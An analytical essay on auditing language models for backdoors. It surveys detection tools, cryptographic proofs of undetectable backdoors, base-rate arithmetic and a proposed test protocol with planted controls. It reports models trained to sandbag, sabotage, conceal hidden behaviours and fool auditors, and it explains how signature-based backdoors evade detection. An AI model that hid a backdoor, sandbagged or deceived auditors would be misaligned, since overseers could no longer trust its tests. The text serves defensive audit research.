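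*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of test repeatable. It contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, all trained not to disclose the behaviour when asked. An automated investigator tried to uncover these behaviours with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model being tested, which suggests that well-organised probing works better than more elaborate techniques.

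The investigator also found planted behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from synthetic documents than in those trained on demonstrations, and stronger adversarial training made the behaviours harder to find. Testing a method only on models trained in one way may therefore overstate how well it works. Many of the behaviours are also not strictly backdoors. Flattery, for example, needs no trigger and should show up in ordinary conversation.

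### The methods compared

Most of the detection rates come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and developers' leading products are generally thought to be far larger. Many of the best figures also come from the simplest payloads, a repeated phrase for Microsoft's scanner and a change of language for *LLM Forensics*. Microsoft's result on insecure code, the payload closest to Northgate's, comes from six models.

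| Family of test | Access needed | Triggers it can find | Triggers it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with varied prompts | Black-box | Those on the testers' list or close to it | Obscure names, combined conditions, sharpened triggers | Cheap to run, but heavy on staff time |
| Gradient search for a trigger | Weights | Fixed patterns, mainly in classifiers | Planted triggers in language models, which it confuses with jailbreak strings | High, and rising with the vocabulary |
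| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | Fixed phrases that the model memorised during fine-tuning | Triggers based on context or length, and backdoors made by editing weights | Fairly low, with no extra training |
| Probes on activations | Weights, and examples for training the probe | Any that appear in the prompts tested, if the signal carries over | Any that never appear in those prompts | Low once somebody has built the probe |
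| Comparison with a trusted model | Weights of both models | Changes since the trusted version, including some triggers based on meaning | Backdoors that both models share | From simple subtraction to a short training run |
| Screening training data | The training data | Garbled text or unusual clusters of examples | Poison that looks like ordinary text or code, and later edits to the weights | Rises with the size of the dataset |

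## What a passed test can and cannot show

If a laboratory runs the best available tests on a coding model and finds nothing, the developer still doesn't have enough evidence to tell customers that the model has no backdoor, though the result can support a weaker claim.

### The argument that tests cannot prove absence

One of the argument's two premises is that a backdoored model behaves like a clean one when its trigger is absent, so ordinary prompts do not reveal the backdoor.

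The other premise is that testers cannot try every possible trigger. Suppose the trigger is a secret phrase of five tokens and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000^5 possible phrases, or about 3 × 10^23. Trying them all would take about ten million years at a billion phrases a second, and a million random tries would have about one chance in 3 × 10^17 of including the right one. In practice, the tester would not know that the trigger had five tokens, or even that it was a phrase.

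If both premises hold, passing behavioural tests, which examine only a model's outputs, does not prove that the model has no backdoor. Tests can still reveal a backdoor, since finding one phrase that reliably triggers harmful behaviour is enough to show that something is wrong. A pass can also be evidence against a backdoor, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many backdoors the test would have caught.

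### Where the premises are weak

The figure of 3 × 10^23 is based on the assumption that only the exact phrase activates the backdoor, but part of a trigger is sometimes enough. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by the phrase "tell me seriously", which researchers planted by poisoning 5% of its training examples. The full phrase activated the backdoor 99.23% of the time, and the word "seriously" alone activated it 20.94% of the time.

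Suppose one token of the secret five-token phrase could set off the payload by itself a fifth of the time. A tester who tried each of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary 20 times, a million prompts in all, would have about a 99% chance of setting it off at least once. The tester would still have to recognise the payload among a million answers, which would be easy if it were gibberish but hard if it were an insecure login page.

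The same study found that partial triggers worked less well in language models than other researchers had found in image classifiers. Adversarial training can make partial triggers even less effective, as it did in *Sleeper Agents*.

A model may also leak poisoned examples it has memorised, and Microsoft's scanner uses these leaks to avoid searching through every phrase. The amount that leaks varies a great deal. Haselhorst and colleagues let a model with their Harry Potter backdoor write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book and would not itself have activated the payload. Their scoring method ranked it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so a single leaked text can help a tester who has a good way of sorting the texts.

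Partial triggers and leaked text make some backdoors much easier to find than the argument suggests. But neither guarantees that a test will find a backdoor, because a careful attacker can reduce both.

### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether an attacker could eliminate such shortcuts. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the firm's classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key.

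#### Auditors who can only send queries

The result for black-box access applies to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

The attacker adds a digital signature checker to the classifier. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can verify. The modified classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the normal output. Otherwise the classifier works as before.

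Without the key, an auditor cannot find even one input on which the original and modified classifiers differ, because finding one would require forging a signature. Partial triggers don't help, since an almost correct signature is invalid. An auditor who could read the weights might notice the signature checker, which the construction does not hide, but still could not produce an input that activates the backdoor.

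#### Auditors who can see everything

The result for white-box access is stronger, because the auditor sees the weights and the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. It applies to far fewer models. The main one is a method called Random Fourier Features, which classifies an input x by the sign of a sum:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

Here x and g_i are lists of numbers, b_i is a single number, and the w_i are the weights that training adjusts. The firm draws g_i and b_i at random at the start. The expression ⟨g_i, x⟩ means multiplying g_i and x entry by entry and adding up the results.

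An honest firm draws each g_i from a normal distribution, while a dishonest firm chooses a secret key k and draws each g_i so that ⟨g_i, k⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum also changes sign, so a rejected loan becomes an approved one.

Distinguishing the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Mathematicians have proved that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are the basis of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, assuming that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few variables (the "sparse PCA" problem). The lattice and sparse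 PCA problems are widely believed to be hard, but nobody has proved that they are.

### Why the theorem does not settle the case of language models

The white-box result relies on a first layer of random weights that training never changes, whereas a large language model has many layers and training adjusts nearly all of its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The attack also makes small changes to numerical inputs, whereas text consists of separate tokens. It reverses a yes-or-no decision, while someone attacking a coding model wants a particular kind of insecure code.

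The attacker in the theorem also controls the training process, unlike somebody who plants documents on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness. In the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier at least as well as those found with the key. So although the backdoor is well hidden, it gives its owner no special advantage.

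Later researchers have moved the result closer to practice. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented the construction with ordinary scientific software and found no difference from clean models in their statistical tests. They did not reproduce the reduction to lattice problems, on which the guarantee depends. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to pre-trained image classifiers of kinds that people use. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model to which the attacker has added random noise, so a buyer who had the original weights would see that somebody had changed them, though not why.

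#### Constructions for language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general and outlined a version for language models. Both results assume that the developer routinely scrambles every model before release with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. An honest developer would also have little reason to obfuscate a model this way, so the obfuscation itself would look suspicious.

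*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and colleagues, shows where such results stop applying when a defender tries to recognise a trigger as it arrives. For a defender with limited computing power, recognising a trigger is easier than learning the model's behaviour from scratch, but it becomes impossible if the possible models are complex enough to contain obfuscated programs. Large neural networks could in principle be that complex, but ordinary training might never produce such a program.

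Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that one common kind of attack cannot have this protection. Suppose an attacker uses 10,000 labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. Anyone else with as many such examples could run the same training and get a model that follows the same rule. An attacker therefore could not use this method to teach a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. The proof covers attacks in which the secret rule influences training only through the labels, which mark the examples that show the payload.

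Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs 86% to 94% of the time, and a defender with the same number of examples did so 85% to 93% of the time. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

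Kaneko's result is reassuring about people who poison public data, but only after an attack has been discovered, because the proof assumes the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. A tester examining a model before release normally has none. Kaneko also notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor. Someone who can write the weights directly can still insert a cryptographic backdoor. Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 by building cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about suppliers and insiders.

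### What a pass is worth: an illustrative example

When detection is neither guaranteed nor provably impossible, a passed test can only make a backdoor less likely. In a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a test flags 90% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 models, first if the test works on every type of trigger and then if it works on only 30% of trigger types.

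| Result | Backdoored | Clean | Share that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all trigger types covered | 90 | 999 | About 8% |
| Passed, all trigger types covered | 10 | 98,901 | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Flagged, 30% of trigger types covered | 27 | 999 | About 3% |
| Passed, 30% of trigger types covered | 73 | 98,901 | About 1 in 1,360 |

Most flagged models are clean in both cases because clean models are much more common than backdoored ones, so a flag is a reason to investigate but does not prove an attack.

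The general formula for a model that has passed is

P(backdoored | passed) = p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of models with backdoors, d is the detection rate for the trigger types the test covers, c is the share of backdoors whose triggers are of those types, and f is the false-positive rate.

A pass lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000 if the test has full coverage, but by only about a quarter if coverage is 30%. The advertised detection rate is 90% in both cases, so a buyer who sees only that figure cannot tell how much a pass lowers the risk. Microsoft's 88% has the same limitation because the models tested all shared one trigger and one payload.

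Attackers also do not choose triggers at random. If the trigger types a test covers are public, a competent attacker will choose from the other 70%, so c is close to zero for that attacker.

The share of models that have a backdoor, p, matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. Suppose a buyer has reason to think that 1 in 10 models from a source has a backdoor. If the test has 30% coverage, a model that passes still has about a 1 in 13 chance of having one.

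A pass can support a weaker claim about a method and a set of triggers, such as "a search that finds nine in ten planted backdoors with fixed-phrase triggers found none in this model." Another laboratory could check that claim.

### Seth and Sankarapu's case against behavioural evidence

Seth and Sankarapu argue in a May 2026 position paper that behavioural evidence cannot support claims that a dangerous hidden property is absent. A model that hides such a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They call a safety claim fragile, though it may still be true, if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or if the evidence does not support the inference people draw from it.

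They consider behavioural tests adequate for claims that testers can break down and measure, such as the absence of a specified bias. They object only to using these tests for claims about hidden objectives, deception and the early signs of a loss of control over AI.

#### How they coded 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 17 laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions to show that governments are asking for claims of this kind. They added four items for comparison, including a 2019 OECD recommendation and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

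The paper records what each instrument explicitly requires, what would have to be true of the model for the requirement to make sense, what evidence the instrument accepts, and how much access to the model that evidence assumes. It then compares this access with what outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, routinely get under voluntary agreements. A green rating means that evaluators can already check the claims, amber that they could with special access arrangements, and red that they would need access nobody provides at scale.

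Sixteen of the 21 are amber and three are red. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour.

#### How well the review holds up

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They count four red instruments in their text but list three in their table, apparently because the text counts SB 1047 twice. They also describe California's SB 53, one of the four they checked, as having no civil penalties, although the law provides for them.

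The coding rule raises a more serious problem. Seth and Sankarapu define an instrument as green if evaluators already have the access that its accepted evidence assumes. SB 53 accepts developers' own tests and documents, so it should be green. They coded it red because such evidence could not show that a model has no hidden objectives. But SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, not to show that their models have no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu read that requirement into the law. They partly concede the point, noting that many instruments deliberately regulate a developer's process instead of requiring proof about its model.

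The review is therefore weak evidence that governments demand unverifiable claims. No EU or US rule requires a developer to show that its model has no backdoors.

The logical argument doesn't depend on the review, and it applies to backdoors at least as well as to hidden objectives. A model with a hidden objective may have to recognise that it is being tested in order to conceal that objective, but a backdoored model doesn't need to, because the tester never sends the trigger. Behavioural evidence still has some value, as the *AuditBench* results showed.

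Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as probes of its activations. In the pilot they propose, developers would make claims that a tester can check on a reserved set of prompts, for instance that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The claim that a model has no backdoor would not qualify, because no set of prompts could settle it.

### What provenance, access controls and monitoring add

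A developer could reply that it doesn't rely on tests alone, because it also keeps records of its data and training, restricts who can change the weights, and monitors the model in use. Seth and Sankarapu consider a similar reply, based on the combined safety arguments that regulators accept in aviation. They answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, but that neither is yet true of advanced AI. This is a good reason not to expect aviation's level of confidence, but it doesn't show that combining evidence is useless.

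Records and access controls mainly reduce p, the chance that a model has a backdoor before anyone tests it. If they reduce p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a model that then passes the test with 30% coverage has about a 1 in 13,600 chance of having a backdoor. That is lower than the 1 in 9,900 chance from extending the test to every trigger type and leaving p at 1 in 1,000.

#### What provenance can prove

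A good provenance record can show that the released weights are the ones a particular training run produced from a particular dataset. It can therefore expose undeclared fine-tuning or direct edits to the stored weights, such as those Microsoft's Lazarus technique makes. Like the records that ETSI's standard requires, it also helps trace poisoned data after an attack.

Provenance records cannot show that the data was harmless. They would accurately list the code that planted the Northgate backdoor as public code from a named source. Unless outsiders can verify the records, they are only as trustworthy as whoever keeps them.

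Even a mathematical proof that training went as agreed would not rule out a backdoor. In the white-box construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the firm runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. To prevent this, the customer would need to supply those numbers, get proof that the firm drew them properly, or have several servers generate them jointly, with at least one of them honest. Proving that training went as agreed also takes considerably more computing than the training alone, and it suits a customer who is only buying computing power, not one who relies on the firm to decide how to train the model.

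Bogdanov and colleagues show that a backdoor can prove who trained a model. The trainer hides a secret pattern in the first layer of a deep network, where the weights are random and fixed. The trainer can later reveal the pattern, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on two inputs. Nobody else could feasibly have produced the pattern, so it would help in a dispute over ownership. It is not evidence that the trainer was honest, because the same pattern gives the trainer a power over the model that its users lack.

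#### Restricting access and watching the model in use

Access controls reduce the number of people who can edit weights or training data, but they do nothing about poisoned text from the web.

Monitoring can catch an attacker using the trigger, and logs of the incident could then provide the triggered examples that Kaneko's defender needs to reconstruct the rule. But that first use may already have caused harm, and a developer cannot monitor copies that other people have downloaded.

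Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or seeing the model's weights. Roughly, the defender works out the answer for one input from the model's answers to other inputs that the attacker did not choose. This requires the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern, and answers to requests for a login page do not obviously follow one.

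The calculation for combined safeguards also assumes that they fail independently. An employee who can change the weights, edit the training records and read the test questions could defeat all three safeguards at once, and the true risk for that model would be far higher than 1 in 13,600.

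## What a test protocol would have to specify

A test protocol for backdoors has to specify which attacker the testers should try to catch, because an employee who can change a model's weights and read the test questions is much harder to catch than a stranger who plants documents on the web. It also has to specify which triggers and payloads to test for, the exact version of the model, how much effort to spend and how to report the result. If it leaves any of these open, two laboratories can both follow it and produce results that aren't comparable.

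### The attacker

Different attackers leave different traces, so testers have to prepare for each of them separately.

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | What testers must allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data poisoner | Put text or code where the developer will collect it | Backdoors learned from a few hundred examples among millions |
| Compromised supplier | Train a base model or adapter and hand it over | Backdoors trained to evade known detectors, and no clean predecessor for comparison |
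| Insider | Edit the weights, choose the data, perhaps read the test plan | Edits that leave no poisoned examples, and changes made after the test |

A developer that can choose which attacker to test for will be tempted to choose an outsider who plants material on the web, and buyers may assume that a clean result covers other attackers too. Microsoft's scanner, for example, might detect a backdoor that someone created by planting the Northgate code in public repositories but miss one that an employee added by editing the weights.

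The protocol should also specify how much the attacker knows about the tests. In their auditing game on sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues let the red team train models to fool the black-box methods it expected the blue team to use, but not to fool methods that read the model's activations. This restriction represented a developer that had kept its white-box tools out of training. It would be a poor assumption about a hostile supplier, who can read the published research on detectors and train against them.

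Testers don't need to search for backdoors built into a model's architecture. Reese and colleagues excluded them from the TrojAI contests because a buyer can compare the architecture with well-known designs and ask the supplier to justify any difference. A protocol could require this check in one line.

### Triggers and payloads

Testers who are free to choose the triggers will probably concentrate on fixed phrases, which are easy to plant and score. An attacker may prefer to use a situation as the trigger. TrojAI's evaluators trained a simulated wheeled vehicle to drive at an obstacle instead of its target when other moving objects flanked or followed it. This trigger works without tampering with the vehicle's sensors. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be a project with a particular arrangement of files.

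The protocol also has to cover backdoors that work only some of the time, because an attacker whose coding model has a million users may be satisfied with a payload that appears one time in ten. In one TrojAI round on language models, each planted trigger had to work on more than 95% of inputs. Researchers later ran the best detector from each team on 12 models whose triggers fell short of that threshold. Four detectors had scored perfectly on the original models, and the worst of those four did little better than guessing on the weaker backdoors. Performance dropped much less in an earlier round on question-answering models, so weak backdoors are not always much harder to find.

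The protocol also needs to list payloads, because testers can flag only what they can recognise. A vulnerability checker may catch a missing database check but overlook a command that copies a password file to another computer. The list should therefore give the measure testers will use for each payload.

### The version tested

Oak, one of the sandbagging models in the game run by Taylor and colleagues, performed poorly on hacking tasks when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. Two-space indentation restored its full ability. Testers who gave Oak no tools could not have seen the difference. Testing a model as a plain chatbot is cheaper, but testers learn little from it about an agent that can run commands.

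In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor had to pick out models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work. Most of the clear examples of sabotage came from tasks that used the software surrounding Anthropic's coding agent.

ETSI's report on security testing covers only the model as a component and leaves its integration with other parts of a system to other documents. A backdoor protocol has to cover both. It should identify the weights by their hash and state their numerical precision, any adapter, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the tools. A developer can't test every system prompt its customers might write, but it can report which ones it tested.

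### Effort

A test protocol would have to specify when testing may stop, which ETSI's report treats as a separate part of test design. Backdoor searches need such a rule more than most tests do, because there is always another phrase to try. Without one, a report that no backdoor was found could reflect an afternoon of searching or six months.

The published exercises set different limits. In *AuditBench*, Conmy and colleagues let their automated investigator write 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58% with the best additional tool. Taylor and colleagues set limits in person-hours. Their blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a correct answer to one of the hacking tasks. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed Oak.

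Whatever the limit, testers have to spend the same effort on each practice model as on the real one, because a detection rate measured with a week's work per model doesn't predict the rate for a day's work.

### The form of the result

TrojAI first scored detectors on the probability they gave that each model contained a backdoor. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting these probabilities to avoid heavy penalties for confident mistakes, so the programme changed its main measure to AUROC, which depends only on whether backdoored models rank above clean ones. AUROC suits a contest, but a developer about to release one model needs a yes or a no, so testers must set the threshold for a yes before they see the model's score.

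Averages can also hide a finding. Treutlein and colleagues generated about 2,100 test conversations for their audit. For two of the three saboteurs, neither the automated summary nor the average scores revealed the problem, but a human who read the highest-scoring conversations found plain statements of intent to sabotage. The protocol should therefore count a single reproducible example as a flag, whatever the average.

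A test that flags a model as backdoored is more useful if it also recovers the trigger. At a 2024 contest on backdoored image classifiers, the organisers showed 100 people the triggers that teams had recovered and asked them to pick the right description from eight options. A similar check would work for language models, where a string of meaningless tokens may set off the payload without revealing the trigger the attacker intended.

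### Planted controls

A protocol can settle all these points and still not show a buyer whether the test works. The best remedy is to require testers to find backdoors planted by others, without being told which models contain them, before their finding of no backdoor is accepted.

Other fields routinely use known cases to check how well their tests work. US law requires clinical laboratories to analyse samples sent by an outside body that knows their content, and to handle them in the same way as patients' samples. Some airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags to check whether screeners notice. NASA generally expects a method of inspecting critical parts to find cracks of a given size at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence, and inspectors can demonstrate this by finding 29 cracks out of 29. The comparison with cracks is limited because someone who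 plants a backdoor may study the test method and design the backdoor to evade it.

In AI, the largest precedent is TrojAI, whose evaluators made 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half. The exercise by Treutlein and colleagues is closer to what a developer would do before a release. They made three saboteur models and two harmless ones from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model. The auditor, who normally does similar work in the company's audits, correctly identified all five within two hours. On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteur models.

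Finding all three saboteurs is encouraging, but they had not been trained in concealment, and they sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. With three cases, we can be 95% confident only that the detection rate is at least 37%.

The sandbagging game shows what can happen without such a check. After 160 person-hours, the blue team reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbagging models. If Cedar had been a real product, with no answer key, the report would have looked like a clean result from a skilled team.

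A qualifying round could run as follows:

1. A separate group, the planters, makes copies of the model and puts a different backdoor in each of some of them. It gives the others harmless training of a similar kind.
2. The planters check that every backdoor works and that ordinary performance has not dropped noticeably.
3. They remove identifying details and mix the copies with the real model.
4. The testers run the agreed search on every model and hand in a verdict on each.
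5. A referee opens the key and calculates the detection and false-positive rates.
6. The verdict on the real model counts only if the testers have qualified.

The second step needs numerical thresholds. Taylor and colleagues required each sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when it received its password. Harmless models could score no more than five points below the originals. Without the ten-point minimum, testers might fail for missing a backdoor that did not work.

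The harmless copies also have to be plausible. Treutlein and colleagues noted that their harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. If the harmless models had behaved as well as the released ones, the saboteurs' scores would have exposed the saboteurs. The odd habits in the sandbagging game prevented the blue team from winning just by noticing that someone had fine-tuned a model. The rules also barred the team from comparing the suspect models with one another. A backdoor protocol should do the same, because the real model would be the only one without extra training.

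People who plant backdoors for a test can plant only the kinds they have thought of, and a real attacker may have a better idea. This limits what testers can claim from the results. But without planted controls, testers would not learn whether a search misses even the known kinds of backdoor, and a search that misses those is unlikely to do better against others.

### How many models the testers need

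Suppose a search catches 95% of planted backdoors. The chance that it catches 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. If the true rate were lower still, a perfect score would be rarer. Finding 59 of 59 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. For a perfect score, the number of planted models needed to support a detection rate d is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(d), rounded up.

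If a search detects all of 29 backdoored models, its detection rate is above 90% with 95% confidence. If it flags none of 299 clean models, its false-positive rate is below 1% with the same confidence. Allowing a mistake or two requires more models.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | No mistakes | One mistake | Two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of at least 90% | 29 planted | 46 planted | 61 planted |
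| Detection rate of at least 95% | 59 planted | 93 planted | 124 planted |
| False-positive rate below 1% | 299 clean | 473 clean | 628 clean |

Small samples support only weak claims about detection and false-positive rates. The invented bank contract described earlier required a search to find 18 of 20 planted backdoors and flag at most 1 of 20 clean models. A search that just meets those requirements supports only a detection rate of at least about 72% and a false-positive rate below about 22%. Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, which supports a detection rate of at least 76%, and five of six insecure-code backdoors, which supports a rate of at least only 42%.

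A perfect score is also hard for a good laboratory to achieve. A search that catches 99% of backdoors has only a 55% chance of finding all 59 in a set of 59 planted models. Using 93 planted models and allowing one miss raises its chance of passing to 76% without weakening the claim.

These figures hold only if the planted models are a fair sample of the backdoors the claim covers. Testing 59 copies with the same trigger phrase is little more than repeating one test 59 times. Repeated runs on one model don't count as new controls either. Conmy and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each model, which improves the estimate for that model but provides no evidence about other backdoors.

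A test that mixes trigger types supports a weaker claim about each type than about the whole set. If only ten of the 59 planted models have date-based triggers, finding all ten supports a detection rate of 74% for that type, not 95%. To claim 90% for each of four types, testers would need at least 29 models of each, or 116 in all.

People cannot closely examine this many models. The final sandbagging game took 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, one person would need about ten years to examine 59 planted and 299 clean models. Large samples therefore suit automated searches, and a human team, tested on fewer models, can qualify only for a weaker claim.

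### Copies in place of new models

Ideally, the planters would train every control from scratch, as an attacker's victim would. If a developer's computers perform 10^19 useful operations a second, a model at the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, 10^25 operations, would take about 12 days to train. Training 358 of them would take more than 11 years. At California's threshold of 10^26 operations, it would take ten times as long.

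TrojAI ran into this limit with much smaller models. Its evaluators trained models from scratch where they could, but used fine-tuned copies in every round on large language models because training those from scratch required too much computing power. Those rounds contained 194 models, none with more than 9 billion parameters. They made up about 1% of the programme's models but took up a quarter of its storage.

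Fine-tuned copies have the same size and structure as the product and take fairly little effort to make. Conmy and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter model by training small adapters. For one set of models, they used 6,000 example conversations per behaviour, half of them ordinary. Editing weights takes even less effort. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which planted backdoors in models with up to 6 billion parameters using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with an attack success rate close to 100%.

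But testers who rely on copies have to assume that a backdoor added in a short round of training is about as hard to find as one the model learned with everything else, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Reese and colleagues found that fine-tuning many models from one source made detection significantly easier, because testers could look for unusual changes to the source's weights. The training method also mattered in *AuditBench*, where the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents but brought only modest gains on the others. Anthropic got excellent results when it tested probes on planted sleeper agents, but it still considers it an open question whether similar probes would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour.

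Using smaller models avoids this assumption, because planters can train them from scratch on poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues did with 72 models. But testers then have to assume that a method works equally well on larger models, which TrojAI found untrue of weight analysis.

A sensible protocol would use both small models and fine-tuned copies of the large model. The people planting the backdoors could put the same ones into some small models through poisoned pre-training and into others through later fine-tuning, then measure how much harder the pre-training backdoors are to find. A small gap would justify more trust in results on fine-tuned copies of the large model, while a large gap should be reported beside the detection rate.

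Using copies of the product also makes false alarms hard to count. If the product already contains a backdoor, every "clean" copy probably contains it too, so a search that flags the same phrase in all 299 clean copies may have found a real backdoor or made 299 errors. Some clean controls should therefore come from other models with good provenance records, and the referee should investigate any candidate trigger that turns up in many copies before counting it as an error.

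### Pass marks and unexplained flags

The protocol needs one pass mark for the testers and another for the model. To pass, testers must find a set share of planted backdoors and flag no more than a set number of clean models. The model's pass mark is the test result that allows its release.

The pass mark for testers should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A missed backdoor in a widely used coding agent could harm thousands of companies, whereas a false alarm means the developer has to investigate. The standard should therefore require a high detection rate and allow some false alarms, but limit how many. A developer that tests 20 versions a year with a false-positive rate of 5% has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. At 1%, the chance is 18%. Staff who see false alarms several times a year may start to ignore them.

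Most flags are false when backdoors are rare, so the testers would first repeat the result on new prompts. They would then shorten or vary the suspected trigger to find which parts of it matter, and then check whether the developer's other models react the same way. Provenance records might show where the behaviour came from. ETSI's report calls the underlying difficulty the "test oracle problem", meaning that with AI, testers don't know all the correct results in advance.

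Testers will not be able to explain every behaviour they flag, so the release decision should depend on whether the behaviour is harmful. Suppose the Northgate model writes insecure login pages whenever the company's name appears, and nobody can work out why. The developer should not be allowed to release it just because no one has proved an attack, since customers would suffer the same loss whether or not someone planted the behaviour. If testers can reproduce a harmful behaviour, the developer should have to remove it and test again. If the behaviour is harmless, such as a change of writing style, the developer could release the model and disclose the behaviour.

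The hardest case is an internal signal, such as unusual activations on certain prompts, with no visible change in the output. Blocking a release indefinitely over such a signal would push testers to raise their thresholds until nothing was flagged. It seems better to limit the investigation to, say, 30 days. The developer could then release the model, except for uses where a failure could kill someone, if it described the signal in the report and monitored for the prompts concerned.

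### What the report must disclose

Buyers need enough information to see what a clean result covers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit of a system's outcomes from assurance, which also examines the process that produced them. The paper borrows this distinction from accounting and models its report template on that field. The template was not written for backdoors, but the same principle applies to them. A report should explain how the planted controls were made as well as how many the testers found.

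The report should give these details:

- the attacker assumed, including what the attacker knows about the tests
- the types of trigger and payload, with the number planted and found for each
- the number of clean models and the number flagged
- how the planters made the controls, and how often each backdoor worked
- the hash and full configuration of the model tested
- the access, computing and staff time the testers used
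- every flag on the real model, with its explanation or a statement that there is none
- every earlier attempt to qualify.

The last item matters because repeated attempts make a pass more likely. A search with a detection rate of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of finding all 59 of 59 controls. If a laboratory can try ten times with new controls and report only its best result, the chance rises to 39%. Reusing the same controls is worse, because the laboratory learns from its mistakes. TrojAI's teams could submit detectors roughly every 12 hours, and in most rounds the evaluators kept another hidden set of models to measure how much the teams had tuned their methods to the test.

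The headline should state only that a given method found no backdoors for a given set of triggers, because buyers may read "No backdoors found" as "No backdoors".

### Changing the tests without helping attackers

The published standard can include the procedure, sample sizes, pass marks and broad types of trigger, while the planters and the referee would keep the particular triggers, prompts and planted models secret. A fixed public list of triggers would soon be useless, and a completely secret test would be little better because buyers couldn't judge it.

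A protocol could follow TrojAI, which released a training set for each round, kept the test models on NIST's computers and cut those computers off from the internet while a detector ran. The 2024 image contest disclosed 12 of its 16 backdoors to competitors and kept four secret. Conmy et al. and Taylor et al. have published their models, which helps research but makes the models unsuitable for a future test.

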